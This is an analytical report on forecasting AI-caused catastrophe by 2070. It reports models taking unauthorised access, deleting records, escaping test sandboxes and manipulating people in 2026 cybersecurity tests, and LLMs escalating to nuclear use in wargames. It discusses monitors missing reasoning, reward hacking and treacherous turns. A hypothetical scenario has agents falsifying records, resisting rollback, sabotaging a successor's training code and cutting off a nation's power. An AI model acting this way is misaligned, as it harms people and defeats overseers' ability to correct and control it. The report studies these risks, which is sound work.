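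Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The other two are Israel and North Korea. Such a promise rules out a fully automatic launch but doesn't prevent a leader from approving whatever a machine recommends.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think a weaker state losing ground might find automation attractive. Militaries are already bringing AI into all their operations, potentially including nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

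### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Several experiments have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders or advise them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) tested five models in turn-based simulations and found all five prone to sudden escalation, in rare cases to nuclear attack. It also warns that human leaders could come to rely on such models and carry out their proposals "with minimal deliberation".

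In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which three AI models led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

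| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It reached the top level twice, both times because the game, which sometimes simulated accidents, replaced its action with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

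Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 multiple-choice scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, but threatened it in 8 to 22 percent. The answers were also inconsistent. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched in only 43 percent of cases.

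Part of the gap comes from counting games in one study and single decisions in the other. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. The rest probably comes from the design of the games, in which models competed to win and sometimes faced certain defeat at a deadline. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), by contrast, models chose the most aggressive option only once in more than 700 geopolitical decisions.

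Such games may be a poor guide to real advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a game in which a nuclear launch brought instant victory with no chance of retaliation. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, so the experiment presented the decision as a move in an academic game. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) points out that a wargame's level of abstraction can affect how much moral judgement players use.

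It is also unclear whether the models are more aggressive than people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both humans and models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the humans' choices fell around the middle of the models' range.

Simple instructions can greatly reduce how much a model escalates. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of the 2024 experiment with one small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. The paper concludes that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But the instruction added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, and a model whose recommendations change that much with the wording would be hard to rely on in a crisis.

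AI models may not always follow instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models in which simulated nuclear strikes took place against a supervisor's commands. It adds that no one can currently verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. The simulations give good reason not to trust a model's advice in a nuclear crisis, but they can't show how likely a war is.

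### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Such weapons could make war easier to start, because a government that sends machines risks fewer of its own soldiers. They could also make war harder to limit, because if drones on both sides return fire within seconds, a mistake could lead to a battle before commanders can intervene.

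Cheap weapons could also increase the number of attacks. A war that kills a million people in a year kills about 2,700 a day, roughly ten times the rate Samotsvety's forecasters estimated for the first two years of full-scale war in Ukraine. Large numbers of drones could help an army kill at that rate, especially if it attacked cities. But if machines mostly fought other machines, fewer soldiers might die.

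Activists say armed drones that strike independently have so far appeared in only a few instances, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on these weapons by 2028, without promising that it would be binding. About 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

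The United States is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Creating it requires a law from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass one. The command's mission covers unmanned systems in general, many of which may still have human operators who choose the targets.

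### Finding hidden nuclear forces

Countries hide some of their nuclear weapons on submarines and mobile launchers so that they can retaliate after a surprise attack. If a rival could use AI to find those weapons, it might think it could destroy them all. The threatened country might then put its forces on higher alert, or launch its weapons at the first sign of an attack for fear of losing them.

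Destroying every weapon would be difficult. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and AI gives an attacker a 90 percent chance of sinking each one. If those chances are independent, there is still a 65 percent chance that at least one submarine survives. If the attacker's chance of sinking each one rises to 99 percent, that falls to about 10 percent. But the chances may not be independent, because one breakthrough in detection could expose all ten.

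Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. They reply that fear of a surprise attack could make leaders quicker to fire, even if the fear was unjustified. That fear could also encourage countries to build more weapons. The United States, China and Russia already want to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons, according to Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

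### Could AI prevent wars?

AI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone to the emotions and errors that lead people to misjudge each other. Economic growth could ease some conflicts over scarce resources, and AI could strengthen defences against cyberattacks.

These benefits depend on how governments use the technology. Better monitoring can reassure both sides, but satellite analysis used to count a rival's launchers can also help an attacker find them. A government also has little reason to trust an assessment from a rival's AI that no attack is coming.

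The 2070 question counts only the wars that AI causes, even if AI prevents more wars than it causes. Suppose that without AI there would be ten wars that each kill a million people, and that AI prevents three of them but causes one more. There are eight wars instead of ten, but the question still resolves Yes because AI caused one of them.

### Would a war over Taiwan count?

Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to become a war.

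In one hypothetical scenario, China invades Taiwan in 2038 and the United States joins the fighting. China's leaders want to rule the island, think their military advantage will soon shrink, and fear that American companies will use Taiwanese chips to build superintelligence. AI models help staff on both sides compare plans, and autonomous drones choose some of the targets. The war kills 1.5 million people within a year.

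| Rule | Does the war count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold's rogue-AI market | No | It excludes human decisions such as war |
| Scrooge McDuck's series | No | The AI systems followed authorised orders |
| Manifold's billion-dollar market | Probably not | AI assisted with the planning but people directed it |
| "But for" test of McCaslin and colleagues | Probably not | The other motives could have led to war anyway |
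| Material contribution, as in SB 53 | Probably | AI systems helped plan attacks and choose targets |
| Standard of the 2030 market | Yes | It includes the use of AI in armed conflict |
| 2070 question | Probably | "AI related" does not exclude war |

If neither army had used AI, rivalry over the technology would still have been a motive for the war, but the war would no longer meet the SB 53 standard because no AI system would have contributed to the deaths. The trillion-dollar threshold would hardly change the answers, since even the least severe major conflict in the Lloyd's scenarios costs $7.8 trillion.

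The rule for attributing wars to AI can change a forecast greatly. One Samotsvety forecaster gave a 20 percent chance per decade of a sufficiently deadly war over Taiwan. Suppose the chance would be 15 percent without AI rivalry, and AI has an independent 10 percent chance of killing a million people in some other way. The forecast for AI is then 10 percent if a Taiwan war doesn't count, 28 percent if it does, and 14.5 percent if only the five percentage points added by rivalry count.

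A similar calculation is possible for wars that AI makes deadlier. If AI multiplies every war's death toll by m, the power law for wars between states implies that the share of million-death wars that would otherwise have stayed below the threshold is

1 − m^(−0.53).

The table applies these shares to Samotsvety's 68 percent, assuming that figure already includes any effect of AI. The 80 percent share in the last row is a guess.

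| Wars that count as AI-caused | Share of million-death wars | Chance of at least one by end of 2069 |
|---|---|---|
| Those that pass a million only because AI makes wars 25% deadlier | 11% | 12% |
| Those that pass a million only because AI makes wars twice as deadly | 31% | 30% |
| Any in which armies use AI | 80% | 60% |

Under the loosest rule, the probability for war alone is higher than the 14 to 45 percent that groups of forecasters have given for a million deaths from AI by any route. Those forecasters must be leaving out many wars in which armies use AI, or expecting fewer large wars than Samotsvety does.

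## Could AI systems out of human control cause harm on this scale?

AI systems that nobody can correct or stop could plausibly do a trillion dollars of damage before 2070. Carlsmith and the superforecasters put the chance that power-seeking systems will do this at 10 to 13.5 percent. Such systems could also kill a million people, though that would probably require control of weapons, a pathogen or essential supplies. No AI system has come close to doing either. But in 2026 several models broke into real computer systems during tests, and these incidents are the best evidence so far of how a loss of control might begin.

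This threat model doesn't require anyone to intend harm. An AI system acquires an aim its developers did not intend, and has the ability and access to act on it. People fail to notice, or notice and fail to stop the system. It then causes harm directly, or gains power that lets it cause harm later. "Aim" here means only a consistent pattern in what the system works towards, so the argument doesn't depend on AI having feelings.

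### The break-ins of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in which they had to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left them connected.

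Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public Python software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 also attacked real systems after failing to abort its task. The harm was far below either threshold, since it affected only a few organisations and no one is known to have died.

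In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. According to a critic's list quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it also told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration was the best explanation, then later walked the letter back. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and they kept pursuing the task even when it could cause harm.

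Experiments support the harsher judgement. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points within the original test, adding clues that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the clues were unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models had no opportunity to do the same thing, and the behaviour may be less rare than this result suggests. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

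In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents, hide evidence or pursue goals beyond the task. Incidents elsewhere look worse in some of these respects. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

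Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, reports that agents in the UK test invented human identities to manipulate people. In another incident, OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board while solving tasks, and imitated its administrator's username. Moody still thinks the word "rogue" is misleading and obscures the real issues. The agents do seem to have been working on tasks people had set them rather than pursuing a long-term aim of their own.

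### Where the chain could break

Developers train models by rewarding results, but a reward rarely captures exactly what they want. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit the difference. When OpenAI rewarded a program for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, the program drove in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. A healthcare algorithm trained to predict costs rated Black patients as less sick than they were, because less money had been spent on their care.

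Neither failure was close to catastrophic. Hadshar points out that a wrong aim would cause great harm only if it were subtle enough for developers to use the system in important work, yet led to extremely different behaviour afterwards. In 2023 there were no public examples of an AI system seeking power for a misaligned aim. The 2026 incidents come closer because the models gained unauthorised access, but they did so to complete an assigned exercise.

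Lack of ability is currently the main obstacle to AI systems causing harm on this scale. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices about what to measure. But the tasks were not hard enough to show the upper limit of its abilities. In a June progress report, METR (2026) notes that agents can already recreate some complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take people weeks.

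The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, gaining access to real systems and resisting shutdown. The break-ins show some progress on access but provide much less evidence about the other abilities.

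Monitoring might stop a capable system. Anthropic found that its newest live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Other monitors, which check a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had written that its environment was simulated. Checking written reasoning works worst when the model's account of what it is doing is wrong.

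Longer plans give people more chances to notice them. If each harmful action has a 1 percent chance of being discovered, a plan that needs 100 such actions has a 37 percent chance of staying hidden, and one that needs 500 has less than a 1 percent chance. A single destructive attack is therefore easier to hide than a campaign to take power from governments. But this assumes that the chances are independent, and a system that found a way around a monitor once might be able to use it every time.

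A system that escaped detection could cause harm with the same malware, pathogens or weapons as human attackers. It would still need machines or people for the physical work, though the UK test suggests that false identities could help it recruit people. A trillion dollars of damage is more realistic than a million deaths, because a system could do most of that damage through computers.

### METR's review and the forecast to 2070

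Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and very unlikely to have a severe, hidden misalignment that affected their behaviour in most situations. If they did have such a misalignment, the company considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Its overall rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

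METR published its own assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that catastrophic risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

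METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so METR had little independent evidence to support or reject the company's claims. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

The reason for the low rating matters more for the risk to 2070 than the rating itself. Reliable alignment training might keep working as models improve, whereas a limit on capabilities protects people only until developers overcome it. Suppose a forecaster thinks today's models are safe either because training works or only because they are weak, and considers the two equally likely. A catastrophe by now would be unlikely under either explanation, so its absence isn't evidence for one over the other. If the future yearly risk is 0.05 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second, the chance of a disaster by the end of 2069 is 2 percent in the first and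 35 percent in the second, which averages to 19 percent.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught a model to do well on such tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even for a period of months. An estimate to 2070 is harder because it has to cover systems that nobody has designed yet.

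### Losing control suddenly

People could gradually hand influence to AI systems without any system breaking a rule. They could also lose control within months if AI took over the research that produces better AI. Suppose one generation of models takes twelve months to develop, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The fourth generation would take about six weeks to develop and would arrive within two years of the start. If a proper safety review took three months, reviewers would still be studying the third generation when the fourth arrived.

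AI research already shows signs of speeding up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as last year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

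A doubling in one year does not mean further doublings will follow. Developers need chips, electricity and time on large computers to test new ideas, and software cannot speed up building a factory as easily as it can write code. These limits could turn a sudden acceleration into a slower one that people have time to manage. They would matter less if researchers found ways to get much better models from the computers they already had.

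### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose basing policy on extinction probabilities, make the best-known case for low risk in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to reorganise their work. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a very capable system can do little harm if people give it few permissions, monitor it and build automatic cut-offs.

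On this view, a model can be safe without perfect aims. Companies should test a system in minor jobs before trusting it with major ones, because one that interpreted instructions disastrously would usually fail long before it controlled anything important. The 2026 incidents partly support this view. Anthropic thinks they would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, likewise sees them mainly as containment failures that familiar security practices can address.

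Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for. One objection is that early tests may not reveal how a system will behave later. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the term "treacherous turn" for a system that appears aligned during training but shows different priorities once it has enough power. Tests are also less useful if models can recognise them, and Anthropic says one limitation of its risk assessment is that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

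The incidents also show that a system can gain access that nobody decided to give it. Good security would make this less common, but an error in one environment was enough to connect several models to the internet. The argument about slow adoption is weaker inside AI companies, which can give their own agents new work without waiting for customers or regulators. The critic whose list Mowshowitz quotes says Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this as ordinary business.

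### The case for high risk

Many people who consider the risk high accept that today's models mostly behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. People can still check much of what today's models do, but they may not be able to check the work of a system that understands a subject far better than they do. Training could then reward the system for plausible mistakes or deception.

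Competition could make this worse. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that every leading developer underinvests in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. Benton thinks that agents smarter than any living person could exist within a couple of years, and that humanity may not survive the transition. If that timing is right, developers will have to learn how to keep such agents under control long before 2070, with methods not much better than today's.

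The main counterargument is that developers are learning from their failures. Biased reasoning has generally decreased across Anthropic's released models, and the company found that more alignment training reduced it. The fall from 80 to 30 percent in its simulated break-ins also supports this counterargument. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this experiment. They might behave better with real targets, or they might make the same mistake as Mythos 5.

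These trends cover only a few generations of models. They are reasonable evidence that developers can reduce a fault once they have found it. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal behaviour this severe, so the trends are weaker evidence that developers will find the next fault before it causes harm.

### Why AI dominates estimates of extinction

Extinction is much harder to cause than a million deaths, partly because the survivors of a disaster can adapt. To reduce a population of 8.3 billion to fewer than 5,000, a disaster would have to leave fewer than one person in 1.6 million alive. If each attack killed 90 percent of the people left, it would take seven attacks to do this.

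An AI system with a lasting reason to remove people could try again if they survived its first attempt, whereas a volcano's eruptions don't depend on whether people survived the last one. It could also study people's defences and change its methods to get around them, while a virus can evolve but can't plan. It could keep copies of itself in different places and wait until people were less prepared. This helps explain why forecasters rank AI above nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction.

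Even an AI system that can adapt would need electricity, replacement chips and repairs. If it killed the people who supplied these before machines could take over their jobs, it would soon stop working. Extinction by this route therefore depends on an economy that can run without people, which is much less likely in 2035 than in 2069.

Personal estimates vary widely. Axios reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of doom at 10 to 20 percent but calls such numbers a "gut feeling", while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Neither estimate has an end date, and people use "doom" for anything from extinction to a lasting loss of control, so these estimates are of little help in choosing a probability for 2070.

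### A failure that stops and one that does not

In a hypothetical scenario set in 2045, thousands of companies use one developer's agents to manage stock, orders and payments. Training rewarded the agents for completing orders, and during a shortage they start falsifying records so that unfinished orders count as complete. When engineers try to restore an older version, the agents reverse the change because the interruption would reduce completed orders. Repairs take 100 days, during which 3 percent of world output stops. At today's level of output, the loss would be about $1.07 trillion.

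Some patients die because medicines don't arrive, but far fewer than a million do. The failure ends because the agents run in a few known data centres, where staff can switch off the machines. The agents are competent at managing orders but have made no preparations to survive a shutdown.

In a second version, the developer had also used the model to write much of the training code for its successor. The model altered that code so that the successor would share its aims, and reviewers missed the change. After the shutdown, companies that can no longer operate without agents switch to the successor. It behaves well for years, and by the 2060s it manages power grids, automated factories and military drones in several countries.

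One government eventually discovers the altered code and tries to replace the system, which responds by cutting off the country's electricity and fuel. More than a million people die within a few months. Other governments could shut the system down only by disabling much of their own food and power supply, and the factories that maintain its computers no longer need human workers.

For the first few years, investigators might be unable to tell which of these two failures had occurred, because in both cases they would see a trillion-dollar loss, a successful shutdown and a replacement that seemed to work.

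## Could slow or indirect harm from AI reach the thresholds?

Harm from AI could add up to a million deaths or a trillion dollars without any single event that people would call a disaster. Saeri and colleagues found five risks whose chance of catastrophe by late 2030 stayed above 10 percent even with pragmatic efforts to reduce them. Two were dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. The other three mostly cause harm more slowly: inequality and unemployment, environmental harm, and the centralization of power. Slow or indirect harm could plausibly reach either threshold by 2070, but much of it would probably not count towards the 2070 question.

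### The DeepSeek share fall

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap AI model that came close to the best American ones. Technology shares then lost roughly $1 trillion in value, according to a reader's comment under *Probability of AI-caused disaster*. The post's author replied that the 2070 question does not explicitly exclude such a loss, but thought its creator meant a catastrophe that AI causes more directly.

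A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price can fall even when nothing is broken. Suppose a cheap rival forces AI companies to cut prices, which reduces their profits by $50 billion a year. If investors value the shares at 20 times yearly profit, the shares lose $1 trillion in value. But customers pay $50 billion a year less for AI, so they gain about as much as shareholders lose. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that stronger competition could cause an abrupt market correction in this way, even if AI makes the economy more productive.

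A fall in share prices does economic damage when it reduces what the economy produces. Shareholders who feel poorer spend less, but if they cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for every dollar they lose, a $1 trillion fall reduces spending by only $30 billion a year. Cuts in investment and lending can do more harm. If companies cancel data centres, builders and chipmakers lose orders, and if AI companies can't repay their debts, lenders have less to offer other borrowers.

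### What would an AI bust cost?

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese news report. If a tenth of that spending turned out to be useless, over $1 trillion would be wasted. Unlike a fall in share prices, this would be a real loss, because the workers and materials could have produced something else.

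Companies are borrowing much of the money. Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, writes that the largest data centre operators' share of new investment-grade bonds rose from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. AI companies also finance each other. A data centre operator may buy a stake in an AI laboratory, which then promises to rent the operator's computers. If the laboratory's sales disappoint, the operator loses part of its investment and the rent it needs to repay its debts. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describe 14 such deals since 2023, which provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt. In return, the recipients promised $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

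The IMF's estimates of the cost of a bust have risen. In January 2026 it thought a market correction could reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points, or about $500 billion at today's level of world output, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. In its October scenario, global output is 1.1 percent lower by 2028 and American output 1.8 percent lower, according to 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026). 凤凰网 instead gives a fall of up to 1.3 percentage points in global growth in 2028.

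The two accounts differ slightly, but they imply a loss of about $1.4 to $1.7 trillion in 2028 alone. As a share of the economy, that is less than a sixth of the medium-term loss the IMF estimated after the 2008 financial crisis. The IMF presents the bust as a scenario rather than a forecast and does not say how likely it is.

Whether a bust would count as an AI disaster depends partly on what starts it. If investors decide that AI will earn less than they hoped, no AI system has done any harm, and a rule that requires AI to be the main cause would exclude the losses. But the IMF lists devastating cyberattacks and AI programs running out of control as events that could destroy investors' confidence. An incident that did a few billion dollars of direct damage could then lead to a trillion dollars of lost output. Of the harms in this section, a bust is the most likely to reach the trillion-dollar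 threshold, and it could do so within a few years.

### Repression

Under Stalin and Mao, the Soviet and Chinese governments each caused millions of deaths among their own people through famine, executions and labour camps. The Khmer Rouge killed between 1.5 and 2 million Cambodians in less than four years, in a country of about 8 million.

AI could make such rule easier to impose by reducing the number of people needed. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff, and even more informers, to watch 16 million people. AI can read messages, transcribe calls and recognise faces with far fewer staff. A ruler who cares little about mistakes could find it useful even if it were inaccurate. Suppose a government is looking for 1,000 organisers in a population of 80 million, with a system that wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 800,000 innocent people, and a violent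 government might detain them all.

AI could also make a dictatorship harder to end. Dictators have often fallen when soldiers or police refused to fire on crowds, as in Romania in 1989, when the army changed sides. Machines that follow orders would remove that check. Rulers also depend on workers to produce goods and pay taxes, so strikes can threaten them. Georgieva warns that AI could reduce labour income and erode the tax base. A government that replaced those taxes with revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to fear a strike.

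The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members how many of the world's ten largest economies would be classified as authoritarian in 2040 under the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. China and Russia are now in that category. The other eight, the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada, are democracies. The median expert expected the number to stay about the same, but gave a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the democracies would become authoritarian if AI progress was rapid, and a 5 percent chance that at least three would.

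"Authoritarian" is the lowest of the index's four categories, so a country could lose much of its democracy and still not count. Measures of the recent trend also differ. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* finds that democracy for the average person is back to its 1978 level. Democracy Without Borders reports that the Economist Intelligence Unit found a slight improvement in 2025 after eight years of decline, though not in the United States.

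Neither LEAP's forecast nor these indexes measure mass killing, and most authoritarian governments do not kill a million people. Better surveillance might reduce deaths, because a government that can find and arrest its opponents early has less need for massacres. Mass killing also doesn't require advanced technology. Many of the killers in the Rwandan genocide used machetes. AI-supported repression could plausibly kill a million people by 2070, but it would often be hard to show that the killing depended on AI.

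### Deaths spread over many years

A million deaths by the end of 2069 would take an average of about 23,000 a year, but the yearly toll could start much lower. If AI caused 1,700 deaths in 2027 and the number grew by 10 percent a year, the total would pass a million by the end of 2069, with about 93,000 deaths in the last year.

| Cause | What 23,000 deaths a year would require |
|---|---|
| Faulty medical advice | One extra death a year per 43,000 users, if a billion people rely on AI for advice |
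| Self-harm linked to chatbots | A rise of about 3 percent in suicides worldwide |
| Pollution from power generation | Data centres using about 6 percent of the world's electricity |

Deaths from bad medical advice would be very hard to detect. Among 43,000 people with the world's average death rate, about 320 die each year. One death caused by bad advice or prevented by good advice would not show up in the statistics, and nobody has a reliable worldwide count of either.

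Evidence on self-harm comes mainly from individual cases. Several families have sued AI companies after relatives who had confided in chatbots killed themselves. The publicly known deaths are far fewer than 23,000 a year, but most cases would never become public, because investigators would need to see the conversations to identify them. Even with the conversations, it is hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a suicide or was one of the last places a person in despair looked for help. About 720,000 people die by suicide each year, so chatbots could also save many lives if they persuaded even a small share of people at risk to seek treatment.

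Pollution is easier to estimate. Power stations cause perhaps a tenth of the deaths from outdoor air pollution, or roughly 400,000 a year. Georgieva cites a forecast that data centres will use 3 percent of the world's electricity by 2030. If that electricity were as polluting as the average, it would cause about 12,000 deaths a year, around half the toll needed. The figure for AI should be lower because data centres also do work unrelated to AI, and it will fall further if power generation becomes cleaner. It could rise if AI's demand grows faster than the supply of clean electricity.

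Together these causes could plausibly kill a million people by 2070, but few forecasting questions would count their deaths together. Manifold's billion-dollar market would count a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves, but it excludes cumulative damage from separate incidents. Its ten-million-death market includes deaths over several months if they have the same source, such as one software fault, but does not combine unrelated disasters. A steady 23,000 deaths a year would never reach a million under the 365-day limit in Manifold's rogue-AI market.

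### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose influence over the economy and government without being attacked or deceived, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Employers and governments have to offer people something because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does that work more cheaply, people lose some of their bargaining power. Each replacement may be sensible. A bank that lets AI approve loans in a minute will take customers from one whose staff need two days, and a government that refuses to automate may fall behind a rival that does. After enough of these decisions, people might still vote and hold office but no longer understand how the system works or be able to change it.

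Unlike the scenarios in which a misaligned system seeks power, this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Better alignment training would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

One objection is that people don't need to work to have influence. Pensioners have a lot of political power in many countries, and voters could tax AI companies and share the proceeds. But pensioners' power depends on elections and courts that other people run and defend. That power might not last if governments no longer needed most of their citizens.

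Another objection is that people would notice and change course. AI could help them by explaining complicated laws or representing their interests in negotiations. This is a good reason to doubt that the loss is inevitable, but it assumes that ordinary people have access to AI they can trust. It also assumes they can act together, since a single company or country that gives up automation may lose to its competitors.

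The change may also be slow enough to manage. Georgieva reports that about 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, and 60 percent in advanced economies, but these include jobs that AI makes more productive. AI has had no apparent effect on overall employment so far. In Asia and the Pacific, however, employers' demand for workers in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 10 percent. AI is changing work, but these figures are little help in judging whether people will lose political power.

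If humanity permanently lost control of its future, that could be an existential catastrophe even without a million deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. People might live longer and have more money while machines or a small group of owners decided everything important. Output would keep rising, so economists would not record any damage. The 2070 question could then resolve No despite the catastrophe.

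Few forecasts estimate the risk of slow or indirect harm from AI separately. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates a 12 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI if developers build AGI by 2070. About half of that risk comes from loss of control over an AGI system, and the rest comes from other routes, including older dangers that AI makes worse. Gradual loss of influence could account for part of the risk, but the estimate does not show how much.

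### Should the lives AI saves be subtracted?

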